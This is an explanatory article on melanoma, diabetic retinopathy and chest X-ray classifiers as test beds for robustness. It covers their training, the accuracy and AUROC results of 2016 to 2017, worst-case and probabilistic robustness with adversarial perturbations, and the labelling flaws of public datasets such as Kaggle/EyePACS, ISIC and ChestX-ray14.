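# Melanoma, diabetic retinopathy and chest X-ray classifiers as test beds for robustness

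## The three diagnostic tasks and the kinds of perturbation

A medical image classifier is a program that takes a diagnostic picture, such as an X-ray, and returns a number between 0 and 1 for each disease it covers. A number near 1 means the disease is probably present. Most classifiers in this field are convolutional neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions of parameters set by training on example images with known diagnoses. A perturbation is a change to the picture that does not change the correct diagnosis, such as a slight blur or a pattern of tiny changes to pixel values computed to cause an error. Robustness is the degree to which the classifier's output stays correct under perturbations.

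Researchers who test robustness in medicine often use three tasks: finding melanoma in magnified photographs of the skin, diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the back of the eye, and lung disease in chest X-rays. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, chose these tasks because public data existed and deep learning had already had visible successes in them, and built and attacked one classifier for each. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack*, studied the same three diseases.

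### What each image shows

A dermoscope is a hand-held magnifier with its own lamp. A photograph taken through one shows a single mole or spot, large in the frame, with pigment structures invisible to the naked eye. Melanoma is a cancer of the melanocytes, the cells that make skin pigment. Ordinary moles, which doctors call nevi, come from the same cells and can look much like melanoma, as can several other brown or black spots described in *Application of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Oncology*. The doctor looks for a lopsided shape, a ragged border, several colours within one lesion or an irregular pigment pattern, then decides whether to cut out a sample or reassure the patient.

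The melanoma classifier decides whether a melanocytic lesion is malignant, so someone must first have established that the lesion is melanocytic. According to *Dermatologist–level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks* (Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues, 2017), melanomas make up fewer than 5% of skin cancers in the United States but account for about 75% of skin cancer deaths, and five-year survival falls from over 99% at the earliest stage to about 14% at the latest. *Enhanced classifier training to improve precision of a convolutional neural network* reports that dermoscopes help, but that even trained doctors rarely catch more than 80% of the cancers.

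For the second task, a camera photographs the retina through the pupil. The picture shows the optic disc, blood vessels and macula (the area of sharpest vision) on an orange-red background. Diabetes damages the small vessels, causing microaneurysms (tiny bulges in vessel walls, visible as red dots), haemorrhages, hard exudates (yellowish deposits from leaking vessels) and cotton wool spots (pale, fluffy patches). *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence and Deep Learning in Eye Diseases* lists these four signs as targets for detection algorithms. A grader uses the signs to assign one of five grades: none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative.

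The classifier reduces the five grades to two classes, referable and non-referable, where referable diabetic retinopathy means moderate or worse. Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016) explain in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* that the recommended management changes at moderate disease from a yearly check to closer follow-up. They also counted an image as referable if it showed signs of macular edema, a swelling of the central retina, while Finlayson and colleagues used the retinopathy grade alone. Early detection matters because doctors can treat the disease before it causes irreversible blindness, but many places where diabetes is common have no specialist to examine the images, according to Google Research's *Deep Learning for Detection of Diabetic Eye Disease*.

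On a frontal chest X-ray, air looks dark and bone and fluid look pale, so the lungs appear as two dark fields with the heart between them. In a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, air has entered the space between the lung and the chest wall, and the radiologist looks for a fine line where the lung ends. A pleural effusion, which is fluid in the space around the lung, whitens the lower part of the field. An enlarged heart looks unusually wide. Pneumonia is harder to recognise. *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) describes its appearance as often vague and easy to confuse with other diagnoses or with harmless abnormalities.

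The chest X-ray task varies from study to study, so readers have to check which task a score refers to. Some classifiers return up to 14 yes-or-no outputs, one per finding. The best-known version of CheXNet covers only pneumonia. Finlayson and colleagues tested pneumothorax against "no finding", which is an easier distinction than the one needed in a hospital, where many patients have neither a pneumothorax nor a clear chest X-ray.

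### The ImageNet recipe

The classifiers behind the famous results were built in much the same way. The developer starts with a network already trained to sort pictures from ImageNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects. The version that Esteva and colleagues used has about 1.28 million pictures in 1,000 categories. Gulshan's and Esteva's teams started with a network called Inception-v3, and Rajpurkar's team with a 121-layer DenseNet. The developer replaces the last layer, which produces the 1,000 category scores, with one that has an output for each diagnosis. The developer then trains the network further on medical images, usually making small adjustments to every layer, in a stage called fine-tuning.

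Pretraining on ImageNet pictures of subjects such as dogs and furniture can help a network classify retinal images. The usual explanation is that the early layers respond to edges, textures and colour contrasts, which occur everywhere, so the network needs fewer medical examples than it would from a random start. Gulshan and colleagues report that starting from ImageNet weights sped up training and improved performance.

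Two details of the recipe bear on robustness, image size and augmentation. The network accepts only small images, 299 by 299 pixels for Inception-v3 and 224 by 224 for CheXNet. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) point out in *ChestX-ray8* that a chest X-ray usually has about 2,000 by 3,000 pixels and that the diseased area is often a very small part of it. Shrinking the X-ray to CheXNet's format leaves roughly one pixel for every 120. Augmentation means altering training images at random to make them more varied. Esteva and colleagues rotated every image by a random angle between 0 and 359 degrees and flipped half of them. Rajpurkar and colleagues only mirrored theirs left to right, so the X-ray network, unlike the skin network, was not trained on rotated images.

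Training works by reducing a loss, a number that is large when the output is far from the correct label. For an image $X$ with label $y$ (1 for pneumonia, 0 for none) and predicted probability $p$ of pneumonia, CheXNet's loss is

$$L = -\,w_+\,y\,\log p \;-\; w_-\,(1-y)\,\log(1-p), \qquad w_+ = \frac{|N|}{|P|+|N|}, \quad w_- = \frac{|P|}{|P|+|N|}$$

where $|P|$ and $|N|$ count the training images with and without pneumonia. If 1% of the images show pneumonia, each of those gets a weight of 0.99 and each of the others 0.01. Without some such correction a network can keep its loss low by giving nearly every image a low score. The loss comes back below, because an attacker uses the same quantity and pushes it the other way.

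Finlayson and colleagues saw a security problem in how medical classifiers are built. If nearly every successful classifier starts from one of a few networks pretrained on ImageNet, an attack computed on one of them is more likely to work on the rest.

### Accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and AUROC

The network outputs a number, but a clinic needs a decision, so someone has to choose a threshold. Images that score at or above it are flagged, and the rest are cleared. Gulshan and colleagues published the counts for one such threshold on 8,788 retinal photographs of adequate quality.

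| | Flagged | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Referable disease | 617 | 66 |
| No referable disease | 150 | 7,955 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased images that the classifier flags, 617 of 683, or 90.3%. Specificity is the share of healthy images that it does not flag, 7,955 of 8,105, or 98.1%. "Healthy" here includes mild retinopathy. Accuracy is the share of all images that it classifies correctly, 8,572 of 8,788, or 97.5%.

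Accuracy overstates a classifier's performance when the disease is rare. A program that labelled every one of these photographs disease-free would have an accuracy of 92.2% and a sensitivity of zero. Precision, the share of flagged images that are diseased, is 617 of 767, or 80.4%. Some papers combine precision and sensitivity in the F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is 0.85 for this table.

Lowering the threshold reduces missed cases but increases false alarms. At a second, lower threshold, Gulshan and colleagues measured 97.5% sensitivity and 93.4% specificity on the same images. The network found about 49 more diseased images than at the first threshold, but raised about 385 more false alarms. This tradeoff is probably worthwhile for a screening programme, though that is a medical judgement.

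AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a choice of threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the probability that a random diseased image scores above a random healthy one. Suppose three diseased images score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four healthy ones score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Of the twelve pairs of one diseased and one healthy image, only the pair scoring 0.4 and 0.6 is in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average. Because AUROC depends only on the ranking, halving all seven scores leaves it at 0.92, but a clinic with its threshold at 0.5 would then miss all three patients instead of one.

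### The results of 2016 and 2017

Gulshan and colleagues trained an algorithm on 128,175 retinal images, each graded three to seven times by members of a panel of 54 eye doctors. They tested it on two other sets: EyePACS-1, with 9,963 images from 4,997 patients at screening sites in the United States, and Messidor-2, with 1,748 images from 874 patients at three French hospitals. They used the majority verdict of eight ophthalmologists on EyePACS-1 and seven on Messidor-2 as the correct answer, and compared the algorithm with those same ophthalmologists. AUROC was 0.991 on EyePACS-1 and 0.990 on Messidor-2. At the stricter threshold, the algorithm's specificity was close to that of the ophthalmologists. *Overview of global publications on machine learning in diabetic retinopathy*, which covers 2011 to 2021, ranks the paper first by citations per year, at about 368.

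The skin result came two months later. Esteva and colleagues fine-tuned a single network on about 129,000 images covering 2,032 diseases and compared it with at least 21 board-certified dermatologists on biopsy-confirmed lesions. The three test sets were 135 images of carcinomas and their harmless lookalikes, 130 ordinary photographs of melanomas and moles, and 111 dermoscopic images of melanomas and moles. The network's AUROC was above 0.91 on each. The dermatologists chose whether to biopsy or treat the lesion, or to reassure the patient. Each dermatologist's answers gave one point of sensitivity and specificity, and most of these points fell below the network's ROC curve.

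The contest that robustness research took up was the dermoscopic one, which used only 111 images. Of these, 71 were malignant, a far higher share than in any clinic. Esteva and colleagues also tested the network on a larger set of 1,010 dermoscopic images, including 88 melanomas, and the AUROC changed by less than 0.03 across the three tasks. Sources disagree about how far outsiders can check these results. *Enhanced classifier training* states that neither the training nor the test data are public, but Esteva and colleagues, in their data statement, direct readers to two archives for the test images and withhold only the training material.

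Results for chest X-rays were less impressive. Wang and colleagues assembled 108,948 frontal X-rays from 32,717 patients, used software to extract labels from the written reports, and trained networks to recognise eight findings. They tested the networks on a random fifth of the images but did not compare them with doctors. The best network reached an AUROC of 0.814 for an enlarged heart, 0.789 for pneumothorax, 0.633 for pneumonia and 0.561 for a mass, the last not far above chance. Without weighting the rare positives more heavily, the pneumonia figure was only 0.516. They concluded that fully automated reading "remains a strenuous task".

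Six months later, Rajpurkar and colleagues claimed that their model, CheXNet, detected pneumonia better than radiologists. They used an enlarged release of the same collection (112,120 images, 14 findings) and had four Stanford radiologists with 4 to 28 years of experience label 420 test images. CheXNet's F1 score was 0.435, and the radiologists' average was 0.387. On a separate, larger test split, its AUROC was 0.768 for pneumonia and 0.889 for pneumothorax. Stanford publicised the work within two days. Kubota (2017), in *Algorithm better at diagnosing pneumonia than radiologists*, wrote that the algorithm beat "expert radiologists working alone".

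The claim that CheXNet outperformed the average radiologist at detecting pneumonia is weaker than it sounds. Nobody knew for certain which of the 420 patients had pneumonia. Each image had five labels, four from radiologists and one from CheXNet, and each reader's score was the average agreement with the other four labels. Disagreeing with CheXNet therefore lowered a radiologist's score. One radiologist scored 0.442, higher than CheXNet, and the confidence interval for the difference between CheXNet and the average radiologist was 0.005 to 0.084, which barely excludes zero. All the scores were also low, mostly because radiologists disagree so much about pneumonia. Rajpurkar and colleagues acknowledged that neither the radiologists nor CheXNet had the side-view X-ray or the patient's history.

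Later studies built on this work. *Analysis of Artificial Intelligence-Based Approaches Applied to Non-Invasive Imaging for Early Detection* includes a comparison by Haenssle and colleagues in which a network reached an AUROC of 0.86 on 100 dermoscopic images, against a mean of 0.79 for 58 dermatologists. For retinopathy, Abramoff and colleagues tested a product called IDx-DR in a prospective trial in primary care. It had 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity, according to the survey *Multimodal Deep Learning for Diabetic Retinopathy*. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration allowed its use without a specialist to interpret the result. The scores of 2016 and 2017 are therefore historical, but they matter here because they made these three tasks the obvious ones to attack.

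These results also came from images selected for quality. Gulshan and colleagues left 1,158 EyePACS-1 images out of the main analysis because the graders did not consider them fully gradable. When they put those images back and counted every ungradable image as needing a referral, AUROC fell from 0.991 to 0.974. Esteva and colleagues wrote that their 1.41 million training and pretraining images make classification "robust to photographic variability". That may be true of their network, but their test could not have shown it because they removed blurry and far-away images from the sets they used to measure performance.

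### Three questions a robustness test can ask

A classifier that does well on unaltered images can still fail in at least three ways, and a good score on a test for one is poor evidence about the other two.

**Does any allowed change cause an error?** This is the worst case. Take an image $x$ with correct label $y$ and a classifier $f$ with parameters $\theta$. Let $\delta$ be a change to the image, one number for every pixel value, and let the perturbation budget $\epsilon$ (epsilon) be the largest change allowed to any of them. The classifier is robust at $x$ if

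$$f_\theta(x+\delta) = y \quad \text{for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

where $\|\delta\|_\infty$ stands for the largest single entry of $\delta$, ignoring its sign. Checking every $\delta$ is hopeless, since a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. An attacker searches instead for the change that makes the loss as large as possible, which Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, write (with a different letter for the budget) as

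$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)$$

If the search finds a $\delta$ that changes the classifier's prediction, then $x+\delta$ is an adversarial example, and the classifier is not robust on that image. A failed search may mean that the classifier is robust or that the attacker didn't search well enough. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, and a stronger attack can lower the measured value.

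The size of the change that epsilon allows depends on the brightness scale. Image files usually store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and an epsilon of 2 on that scale lets every value move up or down by two steps. The same limit is about 0.0078 if a program rescales brightness to run from 0 to 1, and about 0.0157 if it uses −1 to 1. The same epsilon in two papers can therefore allow changes that differ by a factor of two.

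Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the full model and can calculate exactly how the loss changes with each pixel value, which the standard gradient methods use. In a black-box attack, the attacker can't access the parameters, and so often trains or downloads a surrogate model, computes the perturbation on that, and hopes it transfers to the target. White-box attacks are a harder test of the model, but black-box attacks are closer to the situation of an outsider with a motive, such as the fraudulent insurance claimants that Finlayson and colleagues had in mind.

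**How often does a random change cause an error?** This is the average case. Zhang and colleagues call the quantity probabilistic robustness:

$$R(x,\epsilon) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim \Pr(\cdot\,|\,x),\ \|\delta\| \le \epsilon}\big[\,\mathbf{1}\{f_\theta(x+\delta)=y\}\,\big]$$

The bracket is 1 when the answer is correct and 0 when it is wrong, so $R$ is the probability of a correct answer after a random change. If we draw 1,000 random perturbations, run the classifier on each altered image, and get 997 correct answers, then $R$ is about 0.997.

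The same image fails the worst-case test because it produced three errors and the test permits none. The gap between average and worst-case results can be much wider than in this example. Finlayson and colleagues note that adversarial examples are not random and occupy a comparatively small part of the space of possible images, so a thousand random draws can easily miss them all. Zhang and colleagues argue that the average is more useful for medicine, since worst-case settings may be less representative of real applications. That seems right for a badly focused camera, but the average does not help against someone who deliberately computes a perturbation to get the wrong diagnosis.

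A weakness of the average is that it depends heavily on $\Pr(\cdot\,|\,x)$, the distribution that generates the changes, which the experimenter chooses. The same network can therefore have a different robustness for each kind of change. Zhang and colleagues tested two networks on images of colon tissue. One of them, ResNet-18, classified 90.7% of the unaltered images correctly. Its probabilistic robustness was 77.0% under changes of colour saturation, 66.0% under defocus and 40.2% under motion blur. The larger ResNet-50 was more accurate on unaltered images and more robust to defocus, but no more robust to saturation changes and barely more robust to motion blur.

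A limit on pixel changes does not suit every kind of perturbation. Rotating a photograph of a mole by ten degrees does not change the diagnosis, but it may change pixel values along the mole's border by 100 steps or more. For rotation or blur, the experimenter instead sets a range of angles or blur strengths, and can then measure the classifier's worst or average performance over that range.

The measure can also differ. Xu and colleagues report accuracy, the share of images with the correct output, alongside the fooling ratio, the share of images whose output changes after the perturbation. If the classifier gets an image wrong before the perturbation and right afterwards, both measures rise.

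In distribution shift, the test images come from a different hospital, camera or population than the training images. The experimenter does not alter them, but they differ from the training images in many ways at once. Because there are no pairs of original and altered images and no perturbation size (epsilon) to report, the experimenter can only compare performance on one collection with performance on another. If performance drops, the cause may be the camera, the patients, the severity of the disease or the habits of the doctors who supplied the labels.

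The early papers differ in how much of this they tested. CheXNet's training and test images came from the same collection, though no patient appeared in both sets. Gulshan and colleagues also tested on Messidor-2, whose images came from French hospitals that had supplied none of the training images, and the AUROC hardly changed. At the stricter threshold, which they had fixed in advance, sensitivity was 90.3% on the American images and 87.0% on the French ones, but the French set had only 254 referable images, so the difference is within the margin of error.

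## What the public image datasets contain and how they were labelled

Gulshan's and Esteva's teams kept their training images private, so other researchers who wanted to test robustness had to build their own classifiers. They used about ten public collections, and the classifiers' scores depend on those collections as well as on the networks.

Public images let a second team repeat an experiment. Teams can also agree on which images to use for training and testing, so that a difference between two scores comes from the methods rather than the images. *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks* (Filos, Farquhar and colleagues, 2019) provides such a benchmark, with code, for comparing ways to measure a network's uncertainty about a retinal photograph. A black-box attacker can also use public images to train a surrogate model. A researcher can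 simulate this attack by training the target on one half of a public dataset and the surrogate on the other, then counting how many perturbations transfer from the surrogate to the target.

| Collection | Images | Source | Classes and balance | Who or what set the label | Format and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle/EyePACS (2015) | 35,126 training, 53,576 test | EyePACS screening network | Five grades; 19.6% and 19.2% referable | One clinician per image | Colour, very mixed sizes; Kaggle download |
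| APTOS 2019 | 3,662 with public labels | Aravind Eye Hospital, India | Five grades; 40.6% referable | A clinician | Colour; Kaggle download |
| Messidor-2 | 1,748 | Three French hospitals | 26.2% referable in one set of grades | Several rival sets of grades | Colour; on request |
| ISIC 2017 | 2,000 training, 150 validation, 600 test | ISIC Archive | 18.7% melanoma in training set | Biopsy or expert review | Colour, mixed sizes; open download |
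| HAM10000 (2018) | 10,015 | Clinics in Austria and Australia | Seven diagnoses; 11% melanoma | Biopsy for just over half, otherwise follow-up or expert opinion | 600 × 450 pixels; non-commercial licence |
| ISIC 2020 | 33,126 training | ISIC Archive | Under 2% melanoma | Biopsy for the melanomas | 0.3 to 24 million pixels; non-commercial licence |
| ChestX-ray14 (2017) | 112,120 | NIH Clinical Center, Maryland | 14 findings; just over half the images have none | Text mining of reports | 1,024 × 1,024 PNG; open download |
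| CheXpert (2019) | 224,316 | Stanford Hospital | 14 labels, each positive, negative or uncertain | Text mining of reports | Greyscale; registration |
| MIMIC-CXR (2019) | 377,110 | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, Boston | The same 14 labels | CheXpert's text-mining program | Greyscale; training course and data use agreement |
| Paediatric pneumonia set (2018) | 5,856 | One hospital in Guangzhou, China | 73% pneumonia | Physicians | JPEG; open download |

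### Retinal photographs

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, released the largest of the retinal sets in 2015. The photographs come from EyePACS, a screening network in the United States that also supplied images to Gulshan and colleagues. A score "on EyePACS" may therefore refer to the Kaggle images or to EyePACS-1, Gulshan's test set. The two sets contain different photographs with different labels.

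About four in five of the Kaggle photographs show no referable disease. Clinics took them with several models and types of camera, and image sizes in one large subset range from 211 by 320 pixels to 3,456 by 5,184, according to *A Dark and Bright Channel Prior Guided Deep Network* (2020). Voets, Møllersen and Bongo (2018) report in *Replication study* that only one clinician graded each photograph, so there is no second grade to check the first against.

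Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) measured how reliable a single expert's grades are in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*. They used their own set of 1,958 EyePACS photographs rather than the Kaggle set. Three retina specialists graded every image independently, then discussed each disagreement until they reached a consensus. Judged against that consensus, the individual specialists caught only 74% to 82% of the cases of moderate or worse disease, and a majority vote of the three missed 11.9%. False alarms were rare, with specificity at about 99% for each specialist.

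A second panel, of three general ophthalmologists, graded the same images. Where their majority vote differed from the consensus, the most common reason was a missed microaneurysm (36%), followed by artefacts such as dust on the lens (20%) and disagreement over whether a red dot was a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage (16%). If there are no other signs, a microaneurysm means mild disease, while a haemorrhage means moderate disease, which counts as referable. The Kaggle grades may be better or worse than this, but a single clinician is unlikely to be much more reliable than a single retina specialist.

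Every Kaggle photograph has a grade, including some that are too poor to grade. One of the three researchers on the Voets team, who was not an eye doctor, reviewed the whole set and judged 19.9% ungradable. An earlier estimate was 25%. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of Retinal Image Quality Assessment Networks in Different Color-spaces*, had two experts sort 28,792 of the photographs into "Good", "Usable" and "Reject", and dropped the images with ambiguous quality labels. They published the result as the EyeQ dataset, in which 5,540 images (19.2%) are rejects.

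The rejects are not spread evenly over the grades. Adding up the counts in EyeQ gives these shares:

| Retinopathy grade | Images in EyeQ | Rejected for quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,601 | 18.1% |
| Mild | 2,309 | 11.3% |
| Moderate | 4,453 | 22.3% |
| Severe | 781 | 24.5% |
| Proliferative | 648 | 54.5% |

Discarding the poor photographs therefore removes more than half of the worst cases from the collection. One likely reason these cases photograph poorly is that bleeding inside the eye, which is common in proliferative disease, clouds the view. Keeping the poor photographs could teach a network to treat a murky picture as a sign of severe disease, which would matter in any test that deliberately blurs or darkens images. Fu and colleagues point out that they judged quality for eye diseases in general, so some rejected photographs still show retinopathy clearly.

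They also trained three networks on the full Kaggle training set and compared accuracy by image quality. The network that did best on good images, a DenseNet-121, was 91.7% accurate on those, 91.5% on usable images and 90.2% on rejects. The decline is small, but the networks had seen poor images in training. The clinician also had to grade the same poor photographs, so the labels are probably least reliable for the lowest-quality images.

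The second Kaggle set is APTOS 2019, named after the Asia Pacific Tele-Ophthalmology Society. According to *SwAV-driven diagnostics*, technicians from the Aravind Eye Hospital photographed patients in rural India and a clinician graded the images. *BMA-Net* puts the full collection at 5,590 images, but the organisers kept the test labels secret, so researchers have only the 3,662 training images and must take their own test set from them. Two papers that report accuracy "on APTOS" may therefore have tested on different photographs. The images also have no patient identifiers, so researchers cannot make sure they keep both of a patient's eyes in the same set.

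Referable disease is twice as common in APTOS as in the Kaggle/EyePACS set. *How well do frozen foundation models transfer?* (2026) reports it in 1,487 of the 3,662 APTOS images. The difference matters because researchers often train on the American Kaggle/EyePACS images and test on the Indian APTOS ones. If a network had 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity on both, 68% of the photographs it flagged in the Kaggle test set would show referable disease, compared with 86% in APTOS. Its precision would be 18 points higher on APTOS even though it was no better at telling the two classes apart.

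Messidor-2 is small, and several sets of grades are in circulation for the same images. Gulshan's panel of seven ophthalmologists found 254 referable images. *How well do frozen foundation models transfer?* counts 457 among 1,744 of the same images, which is 80% more. A difference in definition can't explain the gap, because Gulshan also counted macular edema as referable, which should have made the older number larger. Krause and colleagues published new Messidor-2 grades that specialists had settled by discussion, and on their other images such discussion raised grades more often than it lowered them, which probably explains part of the gap. A sensitivity on Messidor-2 means little unless the paper states whose grades it used.

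*Toward Reliable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* reported that the labelled Kaggle/EyePACS and APTOS images were still available for download as of August 2025. It also used DDR, a newer Chinese collection of 13,673 photographs from 147 hospitals. Unlike the older sets, DDR marks which images are gradable.

### Dermoscopic photographs

The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) runs a public archive of skin photographs and has released datasets from it for contests since 2016. *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* describes the early ones. The 2016 release had 900 training and 379 test images of melanomas and moles. The 2017 training set had 374 images of melanomas, 1,372 of moles and 254 of seborrhoeic keratoses (harmless warty growths), and 117 of the 600 test images showed melanomas. HAM10000, released in 2018, covers seven diagnoses. ISIC used it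 as that year's training set and included it in the 2019 release. The 2020 release was for a Kaggle contest, and fewer than 2% of its training images show melanoma. The 2024 release contains about 400,000 small crops from photographs of the whole body, so it cannot replace dermoscopic images.

Biopsy makes the skin labels more trustworthy than those for the other two tasks. A pathologist can settle most cases by examining the tissue under a microscope, though pathologists disagree about borderline ones. But doctors biopsy the moles that worry them, so biopsied benign moles look more like melanoma than ordinary moles do. HAM10000 partly avoids this selection bias by including moles that doctors only watched over time or judged harmless by eye, but those labels are less certain.

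Duplicates are the best-documented defect of the ISIC sets. ISIC built the releases from one archive, and clinics sometimes contributed the same picture twice. *A patient-centric dataset of images and metadata for identifying melanomas*, which describes the 2020 release, reports 425 images that are pixel-for-pixel identical to others and attributes them to a clerical error. The organisers kept these images so that the public set would match the contest set, and published a list of them.

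The overlap between releases is larger. *Melanoma segmentation using deep learning with test-time augmentations and conditional random fields* merged the 2016 and 2017 training sets, which total 2,900 images, and had 2,150 left after removing duplicates. If all the duplicates were images that appeared in both releases, five in six of the 2016 training images were repeated in 2017. A researcher who trains on one release and tests on another may unknowingly test the network on images it was trained on. The network can then score well by having memorised them, and its performance on altered copies of those images is also likely to be too high.

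Duplicates are easy to miss because the same photograph can appear under two names or at two sizes. For *Early-Stage Melanoma Benchmark Dataset*, a 2025 release of melanoma images, researchers first removed 146 images whose identifiers matched those in the ISIC contest sets. They then used a program that reduces each image to a short code describing its light and dark pattern and looks for codes that differ in only a few places. Checking the results by eye, they found 33 more duplicates, almost a fifth of the total, that comparing identifiers had missed.

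These collections contain few images of dark skin because most of the contributing clinics are in Europe, North America and Australia, and most of their patients have light skin. The shortage is hard to measure because the releases rarely record skin colour. The 2020 set lists approximate age, sex, body site, patient number and diagnosis for each image, but not skin tone, so researchers cannot report performance by skin tone without labelling the images again. A robustness test on ISIC images is weak evidence about patients with dark skin, in whom lesions stand out less from the surrounding skin and a loss of contrast could do more harm.

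The 2020 training images average about 12.7 million pixels. Shrinking an image of that size to 224 by 224 leaves one pixel for every 254 and removes much of the fine pigment structure that a dermoscope is meant to show. Shrinking also removes some of the blur and noise that a corruption test would add at full size, so the test result depends on whether the researcher shrinks the image before or after corrupting it.

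### Chest X-rays

The labels in ChestX-ray14 come from reports that radiologists wrote in the course of care, and no doctor looked at the images again to label them. Wang and colleagues used a program to search the reports for keywords such as "effusion" and for negations such as "no evidence of". An image got a label if the program found a mention that was not negated. This made it cheap to label 112,120 X-rays. The reports remain private, so outsiders cannot rerun the extraction.

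In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, Oakden-Rayner (2019), a radiologist, checked the resulting labels by eye. He drew 50 random images for each label and assessed only whether the X-ray showed the finding. He judged them twice, first accepting any image in which the finding was plausible, then applying a rule closer to normal practice. The table compares his results with the precision that Wang and colleagues reported for their text mining, which they measured against a separate collection.

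| Label | Wang's reported precision | Correct by eye, permissive rule | Correct by eye, clinical rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 66% | 60% | 50% |
| Pneumothorax | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Pleural effusion | 93% | 74% | 70% |
| Enlarged heart | 100% | 70% | 52% |
| Emphysema | not measured | 14% | 10% |
| Normal | 87% | 76% | 62% |

With 50 images and one reader, each percentage could be off by up to 14 points either way, but the pattern is too consistent to be chance. Oakden-Rayner argues that the labels reflect the reports fairly well and that the problem lies in the reports. Radiologists write for a colleague who knows the patient, so they leave out what everyone already knows, and sometimes they write only that nothing has changed since the last X-ray. A better text-mining program could not recover the omitted findings.

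The emphysema label failed because the labelling program did not distinguish emphysema of the lung, in which the air sacs are destroyed, from subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin, often after an injury or an operation. Of the images labelled as emphysema, 86% showed air under the skin. The pneumothorax label was right in 90% of cases, but 80% of the patients given that label already had a chest drain, the tube that treats the condition. Among the rest, only 60% of the labels were right. A network can also learn to detect the drain instead of the pneumothorax.

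For each disease, he looked only at images labelled with it, so he could not measure how often the labels miss it. He did notice many unlabelled hernias.

ChestX-ray14 is also less varied than its size suggests. It has 30,805 patients, and the 7% of them with more than ten X-rays account for 45% of the images. Many of these patients were probably in intensive care and had a new X-ray every day that looked almost like the last. If an experimenter splits the dataset by image instead of by patient, the training set will contain near-copies of the test images. The public versions also lose information, because they have about 255 shades of grey and the hospital's files had roughly 3,000 to 4,000. A perturbation of one step on the public scale therefore covers about 12 to 16 of the original shades.

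CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR came later, are larger and were labelled with an improved text-mining program, which adds a third label, "uncertain", for phrases such as "cannot exclude pneumonia". According to *CheXpert* (2019), the CheXpert images come from 65,240 patients treated at Stanford Hospital between 2002 and 2017. The third label preserves doubt expressed in the radiology report, but each experimenter has to decide whether to count "uncertain" as yes, count it as no or leave those cases out, so two networks trained on CheXpert may have learned from different labels.

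A recent audit suggests that the labels are still poor. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, asked two radiologists to review 120 images each from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, 20 for each of six labels. The radiologists agreed with 52% and 59% of the MIMIC-CXR labels and with 49% and 50% of the CheXpert labels. For pneumonia in CheXpert, agreement was 35% and 15%. The sample contains far more of the rare findings than a random draw would, so these figures are not error rates for the whole collections. The two radiologists also contradicted each other on about a fifth of the images, so some of their disagreement with the labels reflects how hard X-rays are to read.

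Rafferty and Rajan checked the reports for the 70 CheXpert images on which at least one radiologist had rejected the label. In 64 cases, the report supported the radiologist, and the program that labelled the images from their reports had misread the text. In one MIMIC-CXR example, the program labelled an image "Pneumonia" although the report concluded that there was no definite sign of pneumonia.

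The paediatric pneumonia set is popular in attack studies because it is small and has just two main classes. Physicians labelled the images directly, which avoids text-mining errors. But the patients are all children aged one to five from a single hospital, and nearly three in four have pneumonia, compared with about one in a hundred images in ChestX-ray14. Scores on the set tend to be high and cannot be compared with scores for adult pneumonia.

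### Rebuilding Gulshan's system from public data

The Voets team's attempt to rebuild Gulshan's retinopathy system gives some idea of how much performance is lost by using public instead of private data. The team could not get the original code or training images, so they used 57,146 Kaggle photographs for development and kept 8,790 others for testing. They matched the original share of referable images, used the same Inception-v3 network with the same ImageNet starting weights, and averaged the predictions of ten trained copies, as Gulshan had done.

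The first replication attempt, in 2018, reached an AUROC of 0.94 on the Kaggle test images and 0.80 on Messidor-2, against 0.99 on both test sets in the original. Some of the shortfall came from details missing from the original paper. Gulshan and colleagues had not stated how they rescaled the pixel values, so Voets and colleagues tried several options. Rescaling brightness to between −1 and 1 gave the 0.94, while rescaling it to between 0 and 1 gave 0.86, though many programmers would consider that choice harmless.

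Google's researchers later published more of their training settings. Voets, Møllersen and Bongo (2019), in *Reproduction study using public data*, report a second attempt that improved the figures to 0.951 and 0.853. At the stricter threshold, sensitivity on Messidor-2 was 68.7% and specificity 88.5%, compared with 87.0% and 98.5% for Gulshan's system.

The experiment can't separate the possible causes of the remaining gap. The Kaggle images have one grade each, while Gulshan's had three to seven. The Kaggle images come from one screening network, while the original training set included three Indian hospitals. In private correspondence, Gulshan's team called this the most important factor and said that in their experience it could change AUROC by about 10%. Dropping the ungradable photographs from training made no difference.

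The labels also help explain the Messidor-2 result, independently of the network. Voets and colleagues had only one grade per patient, set by the worse eye. If a patient had disease only in the left eye, the image of the healthy right eye would also be labelled as diseased. A perfect classifier would grade the right eye as healthy, and the test would count that as a missed case.

They did not think their result refuted the original, and other teams had by then built successful retinopathy systems. Most of the networks that robustness researchers test with attacks or blurred images are closer to this rebuilt version than to Gulshan's, because they learned from the same public images. If such a network fails under perturbation, a better-trained one might fail less.

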